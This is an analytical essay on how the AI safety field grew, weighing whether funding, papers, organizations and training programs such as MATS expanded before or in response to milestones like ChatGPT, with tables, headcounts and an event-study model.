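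DeepMind's early links to the AI safety movement are well documented. Shane Legg, one of the three people who founded it in 2010, had earlier won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute. Tallinn invested, and he says Luke Nosek, who represented the investment firm Founders Fund, also pressed safety concerns on the company. But Tallinn first approached Hassabis after DeepMind was founded, and he wanted influence, not faster progress. His money may still have sped up the work. This is most plausible for the Atari player of December 2013, which DeepMind built while it was independent. Google bought the company the following month, so the money behind AlphaGo was largely Google's. Without the early investors, DeepMind might not have existed for Google to buy, but someone else might equally have funded it.

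OpenAI's founders also voiced their fears before they announced the company in December 2015. Elon Musk had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014, and Sam Altman had written something similar in February 2015. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, by then a major funder of AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million, two years before GPT-2. This is the clearest case of a safety donor funding a company that went on to produce several milestones. But Musk and Altman spoke out after AlexNet, the Atari result and Google's purchase of DeepMind, so their worry may have been a response to progress in AI. OpenAI's history is therefore evidence that concern came before ChatGPT, but not that it came before deep learning.

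Anthropic's links to the early field go back further. In 2011 Dario Amodei, later one of its founders, joined a phone call about the Singularity Institute's work between Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. By 2015 Amodei was a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, which began as a GiveWell project, and in 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He and others left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, and the team from the FTX cryptocurrency exchange led a very large investment in it the next year. Anthropic is the case with the plainest safety motive, but it had the weakest effect on the milestones, because it began after GPT-3 and shares in only one milestone, the arrival of agents, which other companies were also building.

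The claim is therefore partly right for each company, though nobody has measured how much sooner the milestones came as a result. Even a modest effect would complicate any comparison of the field before and after a milestone. If money from people worried about AI brought ChatGPT forward by a year, researchers who entered AI safety because of ChatGPT would be responding to an advance the field had helped to cause. But the claim does not require the field to have been large or growing, because a small prize, a few investors and one persistent man at a conference would have been enough.

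### How small the early field was

The main objection is that very little growth took place. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) found that the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013 and that MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014. The Cambridge center and the Future of Life Institute were too new to have figures. Fifteen years after the first AI safety organization was founded, the two oldest together had a little over $2 million a year, and the Future of Humanity Institute spent some of its share on risks other than AI. In 2015 Musk alone donated $10 million, more than four times as much. GiveWell also found that few people with substantial expertise in machine learning paid much attention to the subject.

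MIRI's fundraising before AlexNet doesn't suggest rapid growth either. In the winter of 2005–2006 Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations to the institute. Five years later Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000. Matching offers are a crude measure, since people also donate outside them. But in late 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, almost as much as the offer from Tallinn and Evans.

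Organizations followed a similar pattern. *Timeline of AI safety* lists four institutes founded between 2000 and AlexNet in 2012 that worked at least partly on risks from AI: the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, and two that opened in 2011, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and an Oxford program on future technology. It lists five more such institutes or projects between AlexNet and the end of 2014. Four in twelve years are too few to establish a trend, but the pace clearly increased after AlexNet.

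Defenders of the early-growth view can reasonably reply that several of the later organizations grew out of the earlier ones. The Cambridge center came from Tallinn's campaign, and the Stanford study from the AAAI panel. AI Impacts, a forecasting project that started in 2014, received its first money through MIRI. The growth from one institute to several with budgets of $1 million was also large in percentage terms, though the sums were small. Much of what followed therefore came from the early field, but its growth may still have depended on AlexNet, since the same institutes might have stayed small for another decade if deep learning had failed.

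It is well established that the idea of AI safety came before the milestones. Good had drafted the argument by 1963, and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro had worked out its main parts by 2008. Showing that the field also grew first would take evidence of steady growth that AlexNet did little to change. The surviving figures are too sparse to show this, and they suggest the opposite. The early record would look the same if a small group had its arguments ready and then gained an audience when AI began to work.

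## The case that growth followed visible advances, with ChatGPT as the main evidence

Most of the audience for AI safety, and about 95% of the safety papers in the three-conference count, came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments supplied about $339 million of the $764 million in the July 2026 grant total, nearly all of it from 2023 onwards. The UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, all created after ChatGPT's release, account for 135 of the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount.

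Before that, two decades of argument had produced a field of about 400 people. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described AI safety as "a nascent research community", with regular workshops at the large AI conferences but no conference of its own. On this view, the arguments had already persuaded nearly everyone they could, and other people needed to see a working system before they would be convinced.

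### Papers that date the growth to 2015 or 2016

Before ChatGPT existed, some researchers already attributed the growth of safety research to advances in AI. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched publication databases for work from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, ranging from AI ethics to safe exploration (letting a system learn by trial and error without causing accidents). They found a significant increase in this work since 2015. They attributed the increase to better AI, which led to widespread use with unforeseen effects that "put the notion of AI safety into the public eye".

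Their method can't establish this. They listed their reliance on descriptive statistics as a limitation and acknowledged that growth in the number of journals and conferences could bias the counts. The areas they studied also started growing at different times. Papers on AI ethics had increased steadily since 2003 and sharply since 2010, two years before AlexNet, while AI policy had hardly any papers until 2018.

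Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) were more cautious in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found increasing growth since 2016, which "we assume is partially caused by" the development and use of deep learning. They saw AI safety research as extending a tradition in which engineers worked on the safety of aircraft, medicines and the internet in reaction to each new technology. If so, the field could hardly have grown large before there were AI systems to make safe. But their review left out the online forums where much of the early AI safety movement published, so it was likely to miss work done in anticipation of advances in AI.

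Growth that started in 2015 or 2016 also isn't specific to safety. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that all five AI subfields it examined accelerated after 2015, a change "likely driven" by deep learning, larger datasets and easier access to them. Deep learning may simply have brought more people into AI research, some of whom wrote about safety. Neither of the two safety reviews provides much evidence about ChatGPT's effect. Juric and colleagues collected their data in January 2020, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished searching in November 2023, before most of the research that ChatGPT might have prompted had passed peer review.

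### How a launch could enlarge the field

When a product launches, people use it, journalists write about it, and worries that only specialists had discussed reach the public. This attention leads some experts and voters to ask governments to act.

Releasing a chatbot to the public also gives researchers something to study, because anyone can then test whether it will explain how to make a weapon. Careers probably change last, because students have to finish their degrees and organizations have to raise money before they can hire.

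A measure of one of these steps is weak evidence about the others. The estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023 measures attention, and almost none of those users went on to work on AI safety.

### From ChatGPT to the Bletchley summit

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed, and the total later reached 31,810. The letter also asked governments to spend more on AI safety research, so its signatures measure political demand as well as attention, but not the size of the field, since there were almost 29 times as many signatures as people in the 2025 headcount.

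The Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the letter, dated from the field's early years. Jaan Tallinn, who had been worried about AI since 2009, co-founded it in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. The institute turned the alarm over ChatGPT and GPT-4 into a specific request to governments.

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large, adaptable models on which chatbots run. Its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, gives ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of the technology. A trade-press report, UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce*, called the money a response to growing awareness of such systems and concern about them. No other part of the public money is as directly linked to a product that people could use.

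At that point, safety was only part of the taskforce's purpose. The government wanted to accelerate the UK's capability in the technology, and had already committed £900 million to computing power in the March Budget, a week before the pause letter. In a forum post, *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, Pieters (2023) judged that the main motive was economic growth. Counting the £100 million as AI safety money from April 2023 therefore treats the taskforce's later work as its original purpose.

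In May, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, founded in 2022, wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns and see how many others shared them. Some signatories may have held this view for years. For them, ChatGPT would have changed what they were willing to say in public, and counting signatures would overstate how many people had changed their minds.

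By June the taskforce's purpose had shifted, and the UK government said the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research" (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan set one up in February 2024 (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*).

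The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, and the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had an institute or something similar. Unlike the letter and the statement, these figures are evidence that political demand had led to funding and jobs.

But the seven institutes were not independent responses to ChatGPT. Araujo and colleagues say the British process heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes. In 2021 the European Union had already begun designing an institution to govern AI, and Singapore repurposed a center that it had funded with $37 million in 2022. The case for a government response to ChatGPT therefore rests mainly on what happened in London between April and November 2023. Araujo and colleagues link governments' growing interest in AI policy to rapid progress in AI, but they do not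 examine why the institutes emerged.

*The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), a look back after one year for the Future of Life Institute, lists a US executive order that directed developers to share safety test results, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU's AI Act. All three came after the letter, but it didn't necessarily cause them, and work on the AI Act had begun long before. Aguirre also complained that AI companies had, if anything, sped up.

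### New tools, new papers and new people

If researchers responded to tools they could use, papers on the methods behind ChatGPT should have increased first. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like those rated highly. In the July 2026 project's search of arXiv, papers on this and related methods rose from 43 in 2022 to 275 in 2023, while papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, rose from 81 to 125. The difference is consistent with researchers responding to ChatGPT, but companies also use human feedback to make chatbots more helpful, so many researchers working on human feedback may have had no interest in safety.

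Researchers in other fields responded to ChatGPT at different speeds. *A Systematic Review of Generative AI for Teaching and Learning Practice* (2024) counted 38 papers in 2022 and 273 in 2023, and attributed the increase to ChatGPT, though a review of generative AI was likely to find few papers from before the technology was popular. In the sciences, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that the share of papers using AI kept growing on its earlier trend after ChatGPT's release and accelerated only later. It attributed the delay to the time scientists needed to adopt the new tools and publish their results. The number of safety papers at the leading conferences followed a similar course, rising most steeply in 2024.

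AI research as a whole was growing quickly too. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that growth in accepted papers at five leading conferences picked up in 2022 and was strongest from 2023 to 2025, but made no claim about the cause. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covered AI research from 2020 to 2025, found the steepest growth in safety and robustness.

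Silva found that AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety's share rose about 13-fold. Reclassification is unlikely to explain the flat ethics share, because the study counts most work on social bias in chatbots as ethics. ChatGPT drew attention to bias and privacy as well as to dangerous AI, so if attention alone determined what researchers studied, ethics should have gained too. Something specific to safety seems to have mattered, perhaps new tools or new institutions. Silva placed the turning point between 2023 and 2024, and considered this consistent with accounts that date safety's institutional rise to 2023.

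Most of the new papers came from outside the organizations that had built the field. Between 2019 and 2026, safety papers at the three main conferences with a link to a tracked safety organization or funder rose from 5 to 150. Papers without such a link rose from 4 to 804, accounting for 85% of the total increase. Some of the linked papers also came from outside the early field. Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers across all years, more than any other tracked organization, and researchers at a large company can take up safety for the same reasons as anyone else.

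These newcomers may have followed the milestones even if the core did not. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the core's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described a close-knit community with its own jargon, rooted in effective altruism and concern for the long-term future, that relies heavily on trust and reputation. People in such a community could hear about progress in language models, and argue over what it meant, well before ChatGPT. A doctoral student in language processing who had never read those forums is more likely to have become interested after using a chatbot.

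If the two groups differ in this way, the total number of papers would rise sharply after ChatGPT even if the core had carried on as before. The evidence for this is indirect, because the data on papers include affiliations and funders but not motives.

The newcomers also seem to have changed what published safety research is about. In Silva's collection, interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, make up 72% of safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers deal mainly with controlling or testing dangerous systems, deception by models, or biological weapons, the topics closest to the early field's fears. The shift is probably smaller than it looks, because the field's core researchers often publish in reports and blog posts that conference counts leave out. Still, much of the growth after ChatGPT was in work that people can do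 without believing AI could cause a catastrophe.

There is less evidence about careers. The compiler of the headcounts found that 45 researchers listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022 and over 300 did in 2025. Adding a label takes seconds, so some of them had probably worked on the subject for years before listing it.

MATS, a program that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has grown since ChatGPT's release. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors in a cohort that finished before the release, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* lists 63 scholars, and MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors. But cohort size reflects how many people the program could fund and supervise, not how many wanted to join. The best evidence on demand is a remark in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, written while applications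 for summer 2023 were open. The program had advertised more widely, including on YouTube and TikTok, but had "yet to see a massive influx of applicants" from those sources. At least in its first few months, ChatGPT had not obviously led large numbers of people into AI safety careers.

### Organizations founded before ChatGPT

Many of the field's technical organizations already existed when ChatGPT came out, which is the main difficulty for this explanation. The table uses the founding years in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the later of the two headcounts, to compare two-year periods. It counts Apart Research once, as before, and adds the papers from the three-conference count.

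| | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety organizations founded | 3 | 23 | 25 |
| Non-technical safety organizations founded | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 35 | 79 | 471 |
| All papers accepted there | 6,370 | 9,672 | 15,524 |

Technical foundings jumped in 2021–2022 and then stayed level, with 24 in that period and 24 in 2023–2024 if METR is counted in 2022. The later organizations aren't noticeably larger, either. The organizations from each period had a little over 200 staff combined in 2025. The list tends to miss groups that have closed, so it probably leaves out more from the earlier period than from the later one. ChatGPT therefore can't explain when the technical organizations appeared.

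Some donors also increased their funding before ChatGPT. In the July 2026 project's data, grants for AI governance rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. They nearly tripled in the year before ChatGPT could have had much effect and less than doubled in the year after, although the compiler of the figures described governance as having exploded after ChatGPT. FTX money complicates the comparison because it arrived in 2022 and disappeared that November.

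Some of the people who founded organizations in 2021 and 2022 may have been responding to an earlier advance, such as GPT-3. Founding dates alone are not evidence of this, because almost any date since 2012 comes shortly after a milestone. Showing it would require evidence about what particular founders were thinking.

The claim is more convincing if it is limited to policy groups, campaigners, governments and university researchers. They plausibly responded to ChatGPT, and the technical organizations mostly did not. Non-technical foundings tripled after ChatGPT, and not only because of governments. Excluding the British, American and European bodies, and MIRI, which the list counts again in 2024 because it turned to advocacy, 14 foundings remain, compared with 6 in the previous two years. The 14 include the campaign groups Pause AI and ControlAI, both founded in 2023. Safety papers increased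 sixfold between the same periods, while all accepted papers increased by 60%.

The older organizations also sped up the response. The Future of Life Institute could publish its letter eight days after GPT-4 because it had existed since 2014, and the Center for AI Safety had opened the year before its statement. When the British government wanted specialists in 2023, it could recruit people who had spent years on the subject. Without them, ministers might have been just as alarmed by ChatGPT but would have taken longer to find people to hire.

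## The case that growth kept its own pace

On the third view, the size of the AI safety field depends on teaching and hiring. The specialists whom the British government recruited in 2023, for example, had learned the subject from someone. People in the field train newcomers, some of whom start organizations that hire and train more people. Growth compounds because the number who join each year depends on how many are already there. A famous AI launch does not change the number of teachers or the budget that pays them, at least not that year.

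Unlike the case for ChatGPT, the view that growth kept its own pace explains why technical organizations appeared no faster after ChatGPT's release than in the two years before.

### The fitted curves

The compiler of the two headcounts fitted curves to the 2025 lists for 2010 to 2025. The technical curves were exponential, with organizations growing by 24% a year and staff by 21%. At 24%, a total doubles in a little over three years. The numbers of non-technical organizations and staff fitted a straight line instead, which adds the same number every year.

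A constant growth rate over fifteen years would be surprising if milestones mattered much. The period runs from before AlexNet to after DeepSeek R1, and some milestones in it drew far more attention than others. If each one brought in many recruits, growth should have jumped after AlphaGo and again after ChatGPT, and slowed in 2017 and 2018, when nothing comparable happened.

Forecasting is a harder test than describing the past. The compiler's 2022 curve, which used no data from after ChatGPT's release, predicted 484 technical staff in 2025. The actual count was 620, so the forecast was 22% too low. Later corrections cut the count to 604 and the error to about 20%. Supporters of the steady-growth view could call this a decent result for a three-year forecast. But the count was higher than predicted, as it would be if ChatGPT had sped up growth, and the UK's AI Security Institute alone has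 50 of the technical staff.

But the forecast was also based on an incomplete list. The compiler counted 20 technical organizations in 2022, while the 2025 list has 39 founded by the end of 2022. A forecast based on the fuller list would have been higher, possibly above 620.

The two headcounts show technical staff growing from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26% a year, close to the 28% that the 2022 curve gave for earlier years. However, the 300 included about 80 independent researchers and others whom the 2025 list leaves out. Without them, the rise is from 220 to 620, or 41% a year, partly because the 2025 list includes more organizations. The headcounts are therefore consistent with either a steady rate or a marked acceleration.

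### What a smooth curve can hide

A running total of organizations looks smooth even when foundings are irregular, because each new organization stays in the total and few on the list ever close. The yearly growth rates behind the 24% curve were anything but steady. Counting Apart Research once, and removing the three organizations that closed in 2024, gives these totals:

| Year | Technical organizations active | Growth over the previous year |
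|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | 0% |
| 2016 | 10 | 100% |
| 2017 | 11 | 10% |
| 2018 | 13 | 18% |
| 2019 | 13 | 0% |
| 2020 | 16 | 23% |
| 2021 | 25 | 56% |
| 2022 | 39 | 56% |
| 2023 | 49 | 26% |
| 2024 | 61 | 24% |

The early growth percentages mean little because the total was so small that five new organizations doubled it in 2016. In the later years, which are more informative, growth was fastest in 2021 and 2022, then returned to about the average rate in the year after ChatGPT's release. This fits poorly with a constant growth rate, and even less well with the idea that ChatGPT caused the technical organizations to multiply.

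The compiler described the technical field as growing slowly until about 2020 and rapidly afterwards. Any exponential growth looks that way on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line that bends only if the rate changes.

The straight line for non-technical work also hides an acceleration. Organizations founded between 2016 and 2022 had 245 non-technical staff in 2025, or 35 per founding year. Those founded in 2023 and 2024 had 184, or 92 per founding year, and still about 50 without the British, American and European government bodies. The compiler noticed the acceleration around 2023 but found that a straight line still fitted well. A straight line also contradicts the idea that growth compounds, with a bigger field recruiting more people each year.

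The staff curves are the weakest evidence for steady growth because they count each organization's 2025 staff from the year it was founded. About three in five of the technical staff in the 2025 count work at organizations that existed by the end of 2022. The curves would look the same even if all of those people had joined after ChatGPT's release.

The fitted rates also depend on the compiler's assumptions. In the 2022 version, the number of staff grew by 28% a year and the number of organizations by 14%. In the 2025 version, staff grew slightly more slowly than organizations. The 2022 version assumed that each organization grew from nothing, which makes staff rise faster than organizations. Assuming fixed sizes brings the two rates close together.

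Even a constant growth rate would not show that advances in AI had no effect. In 2022 the compiler expected the growth to continue partly because advances in AI would make powerful AI easier to imagine and safety research easier to fund. Milestones also came every year or two, so if people take a year or more to respond to each one, the responses overlap and add up to nearly steady growth.

### How the field trains its own recruits

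MATS, the program that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, provides evidence of compounding beyond the growth curves. In *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, a talk to a Japanese research network, Kidd said he became interested in AI safety during a physics doctorate and found hardly any route into the field. He joined the MATS pilot as one of five scholars, then stayed to help run the program. The table gives the intake for eight of its first ten cohorts.

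| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 5 | – |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 |

MATS nearly doubled its intake in the winter of 2022–23, but ChatGPT did not cause the increase. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022) gives an application deadline of 24 October, five weeks before ChatGPT's release. People who became interested because of ChatGPT could first apply for the summer of 2023, for which *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* (2023) gives a deadline of 7 May. That cohort had 60 scholars, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues' *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (2023), only two more than the one before. The next large increase came in the summer of 2024, when the program also had twice as many mentors,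 according to *Guang-Yuan Hao*, a fellow's profile page published by MATS.

The winter 2022–23 cohort also included trainees who later became mentors. MATS's *Winter 2023* lists Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland. In 2023, Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Hoogland founded Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training. The two organizations had 27 staff between them in the 2025 headcount. Hoogland was a MATS mentor by the following winter, and Hobbhahn later became one too. Their organizations count as growth after ChatGPT, but both men had applied to the program before it came out. Hobbhahn says in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Although this appears in an advertisement for the program, a founder has little reason to give away credit.

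The same advertisement gives a total of 446 fellows over four years. About 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded startups in the field. Roughly, one program with two cohorts of 60 a year would add 96 people annually if 80% stayed in the field. That is 19% of the approximately 500 technical researchers MATS estimated there were in early 2024, close to the 21% annual growth on the fitted curve.

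The true contribution is smaller, because 37% of scholars in the winter of 2023–24 said they would have done alignment research anyway, with or without a mentor. The alumni figures may also make the program look more successful than it is, since MATS (2026) warns that its alumni survey is voluntary and skewed toward successful graduates. Adding up the intake of several programs would also count some people more than once. Of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine such fellowships, 139 had attended at least one other. Still, a few programs of this size could sustain growth of 20% a year even if AI news drew no one into the field.

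Training takes time, which tends to smooth out any response to an advance in AI. A fellow admitted in the summer of 2023 spent two to three months on the main program and might then take an extension of six months or more, so they could easily start their first job in the field in 2024. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that within five months of finishing, 61% of scholars were working full time on AI safety, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had not found employment. The doctoral students will take years to join an organization's staff. A burst of interest in December 2022 would therefore add to the headcount gradually over several years.

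Programs like MATS also reproduce the field's existing interests. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said that the proportion of governance researchers in MATS had hardly changed in two years. Governments had meanwhile set up institutes. A committee of 20 to 40 established researchers and leaders rates prospective MATS mentors, and it tends to rate governance researchers lower.

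### More applicants, not many more places

Interest in joining the field has grown much faster than 20% or so a year. Applications to MATS rose fivefold, from 429 for winter 2023–24 to about 2,200 for summer 2026, while the number of places roughly doubled. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of the people who built MATS, says that applications were growing 1.8-fold a year from would-be fellows and 2.2-fold from would-be mentors, while the number of researchers put to work was growing only 1.25-fold. The author admits to thin evidence and a personal interest in the question, but the MATS applicant numbers support the 1.8-fold rate.

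This is the best evidence that capacity sets the pace of growth, and also the main reason to doubt that advances in AI are irrelevant. Those advances may have increased the number of applicants while program managers and donors decided how many were admitted. Headcount would then grow steadily even as applications boomed. Applications could also have risen because MATS became better known and advertised more widely.

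The limits on capacity seem to have changed over time. In early 2024, MATS said it was limited by a shortage of money and mentors' time, and 95% of mentors said that another scholar would take time from their own projects. By the summer of 2025, MATS had 115 prospective mentors and used 57, so willing mentors were less scarce.

Some of the limits on growth were deliberate. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, grantmakers sometimes held back young organizations' growth, and an influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement because it would dilute the quality of the field. That policy has since loosened, at least at MATS. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) announced a move to three cohorts a year and a new track for people who want to start organizations. If capacity is what limits growth, growth should speed up after such changes even in a year with few AI advances.

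### Donors and the collapse of FTX

Grants often cover several years, which keeps budgets steady regardless of advances in AI. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million over five years. The center's spending under that grant in 2023 therefore reflected a decision donors made before ChatGPT existed.

Most philanthropic money also came from very few people. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, whose main donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, spent about $46 million on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, spent about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund spent roughly $4 million, and about 40% of its 2022 income came from Open Philanthropy. With so few donors, one person's budget or investment losses can affect the field's growth more than a new model.

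The collapse of the FTX Future Fund was an extreme case of AI safety funding changing for reasons unrelated to AI capabilities. The fund began in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety by August, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in all of 2023. Its grants included $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to a mathematician at Cornell for work on alignment theory. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and many recipients had to return money they had received since 11 August.

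On this view, growth departs from its usual rate after funding changes, and FTX's rise and fall partly fit that pattern. The number of new technical organizations fell from 14 in 2022, the FTX Future Fund's only year, to 10 in 2023. But it recovered to 15 in 2024 without the fund, and the surge in foundings had started in 2021, before the fund existed. Donations from other cryptocurrency fortunes were large in 2021, including $15.6 million to MIRI from an anonymous donor, but several of that year's new groups were university laboratories or companies with other sources of income. The surge also began a year after GPT-3 came out, so advances in AI may have contributed to it.

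The year 2023 is a poor test of the steady-growth view because FTX collapsed nineteen days before ChatGPT's release, and the two events pushed growth in opposite directions. Ordinary growth in 2023 could mean that neither event mattered much, or that their effects canceled out.

MATS nearly shrank in this period. For winter 2023–24, it cut scholars' pay from $40 to $30 an hour, which it estimated made room for about 18 more people. At the old rate, the cohort would have had about 45 scholars, down from 58 a year earlier, despite nearly seven applicants for every place. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* attributes the pay cut to limited funding and does not mention FTX.

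## How long a response takes and how to detect one

People respond to a milestone at different speeds. A journalist can write about a new chatbot the day it appears, while a student who starts a doctorate because of it will need about five years to finish. Detecting ChatGPT's effect on AI safety therefore requires estimating when the effect should appear in each count and how that count would have changed without ChatGPT.

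### Expected lags

For each kind of count, the table gives a reasonable response lag and the date from which an effect of ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, should be visible.

| Count | What has to happen first | Expected lag | Visible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories and open letters | Someone writes, and others sign | Days to weeks | December 2022 |
| Applications to training programs | The next application round opens | Months | Spring 2023 |
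| Grants | Applicants write proposals and a funder reviews them | Several months to a year | 2023 |
| Conference papers | Researchers do the work, meet a deadline and pass review | One or two submission cycles | Late 2023, fully in 2024 |
| New organizations | Founders leave their jobs and raise money | One to two years | 2024 |
| Finished doctorates | Students gain admission and complete the degree | Five years or more | 2028 |

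Short lags are the easiest to check. The pause letter, for example, appeared eight days after GPT-4. The timing of applications depends on each program's schedule. At MATS, the first application round after ChatGPT's release closed in May 2023.

The delay is well documented for only a few organizations. The Cambridge center opened about two years after Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn shared a taxi, and Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland founded their organizations within about a year of joining MATS. If one to two years is typical, most founders in the 2021 and 2022 surge of technical organizations decided to start them between 2019 and 2021, around the time of GPT-3.

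Doctorates are slow mainly because of the years of study. Admissions committees add a small obstacle for people who change fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that for applicants whose earlier work was an average distance from the new field, the chance of admission fell by 0.8 percentage points from a baseline of 15%. That is too little to delay a field's growth much.

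Established scientists can change topic without a new degree. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that researchers moved to new topics in response to tension between the United States and China, even though the formal institutions of American science had not changed. But it also describes a "pivot penalty" of fewer citations and greater professional risk, which gives researchers a reason to wait to see whether a new subject lasts.

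The COVID-19 pandemic gives an idea of the fastest response science can manage. *COVIDScholar* (2020), a paper on a platform for collecting research on the disease, counted 91 new papers in January 2020 and 7,135 in April, and concluded that research had by then reached full capacity. According to *One-Year In* (2022), output stayed at over 10,000 papers a month from May, and thousands of researchers new to the subject accounted for the surge. *Publication Patterns' Changes due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aviv-Reuven and Rosenfeld, 2020) found that journals accepted papers on COVID-19 significantly faster, partly at the expense of other work. Funding also moved within the year. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2021) found that life science fields unrelated to COVID-19 had lost funding and showed no sign of recovering it by the end of 2020.

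AI safety researchers had no such emergency to speed up their work in 2023, and conferences do not move their deadlines because a subject is popular. The shortest lag to expect for papers is therefore about four months, and a year is more likely.

Finished papers are also a late sign that researchers have changed course. In a January 2021 survey reported in *Loss of New Ideas* (2021), scientists who had not worked on COVID-19 had published 9.0% fewer papers than before and submitted 14.8% fewer. New projects fell much more, with the share of scientists who had started none rising from 8.9% in 2019 to 27.0% in 2020. Researchers moving into AI safety in 2023 would likewise have shown up first in new projects, which nobody counted.

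Some responses take a decade. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning after 2013. Those who kept to their earlier topics had less influence on the field, and their disadvantage grew gradually over the decade. A test for a jump in 2013 alone would have missed most of this effect.

### The event-study model

An event study compares a count after a dated event with what its earlier trend predicted. A common way to do this is segmented regression, which fits one line to the years before the event and another to the years after. For a yearly count of papers, the model is:

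log(Nₜ) = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·Dₜ·(t − T) + eₜ

The logarithm of the count is the sum of a starting level, a trend, a step after the event, a change in slope after the event and an error term.

- Nₜ is the number of papers in year t, and T is the first year after the event.
- a is the starting level and b the trend before the event. Because the count is in logarithms, b = 0.31 means growth of 36% a year.
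- Dₜ is 0 before year T and 1 from then on. The step c is therefore the gap that opens in year T between the new line and the old trend.
- d is the amount by which yearly growth, in logarithms, changes after the event.
- eₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained in year t.

According to *Time series analysis for psychological research*, a change in level indicates an immediate effect and a change in slope indicates a more gradual one. The lags above suggest that ChatGPT should have changed the slope of the paper count more than its level.

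*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tested whether em-dashes, which chatbots are known for using, became more common in medical preprints after ChatGPT's release. It used 24 quarters of data and a model registered before the analysis, with the break at the release. It found almost no earlier trend (a slope of 0.010 per quarter) and no upward step, but a sharp change of slope (0.199 per quarter). The share of preprints with em-dashes stayed at about 4% for three quarters after the release, doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. Using a chatbot to polish a paper requires no new grant, training or project, and its effect still took about a year to become visible, so research on a new subject is unlikely to appear faster.

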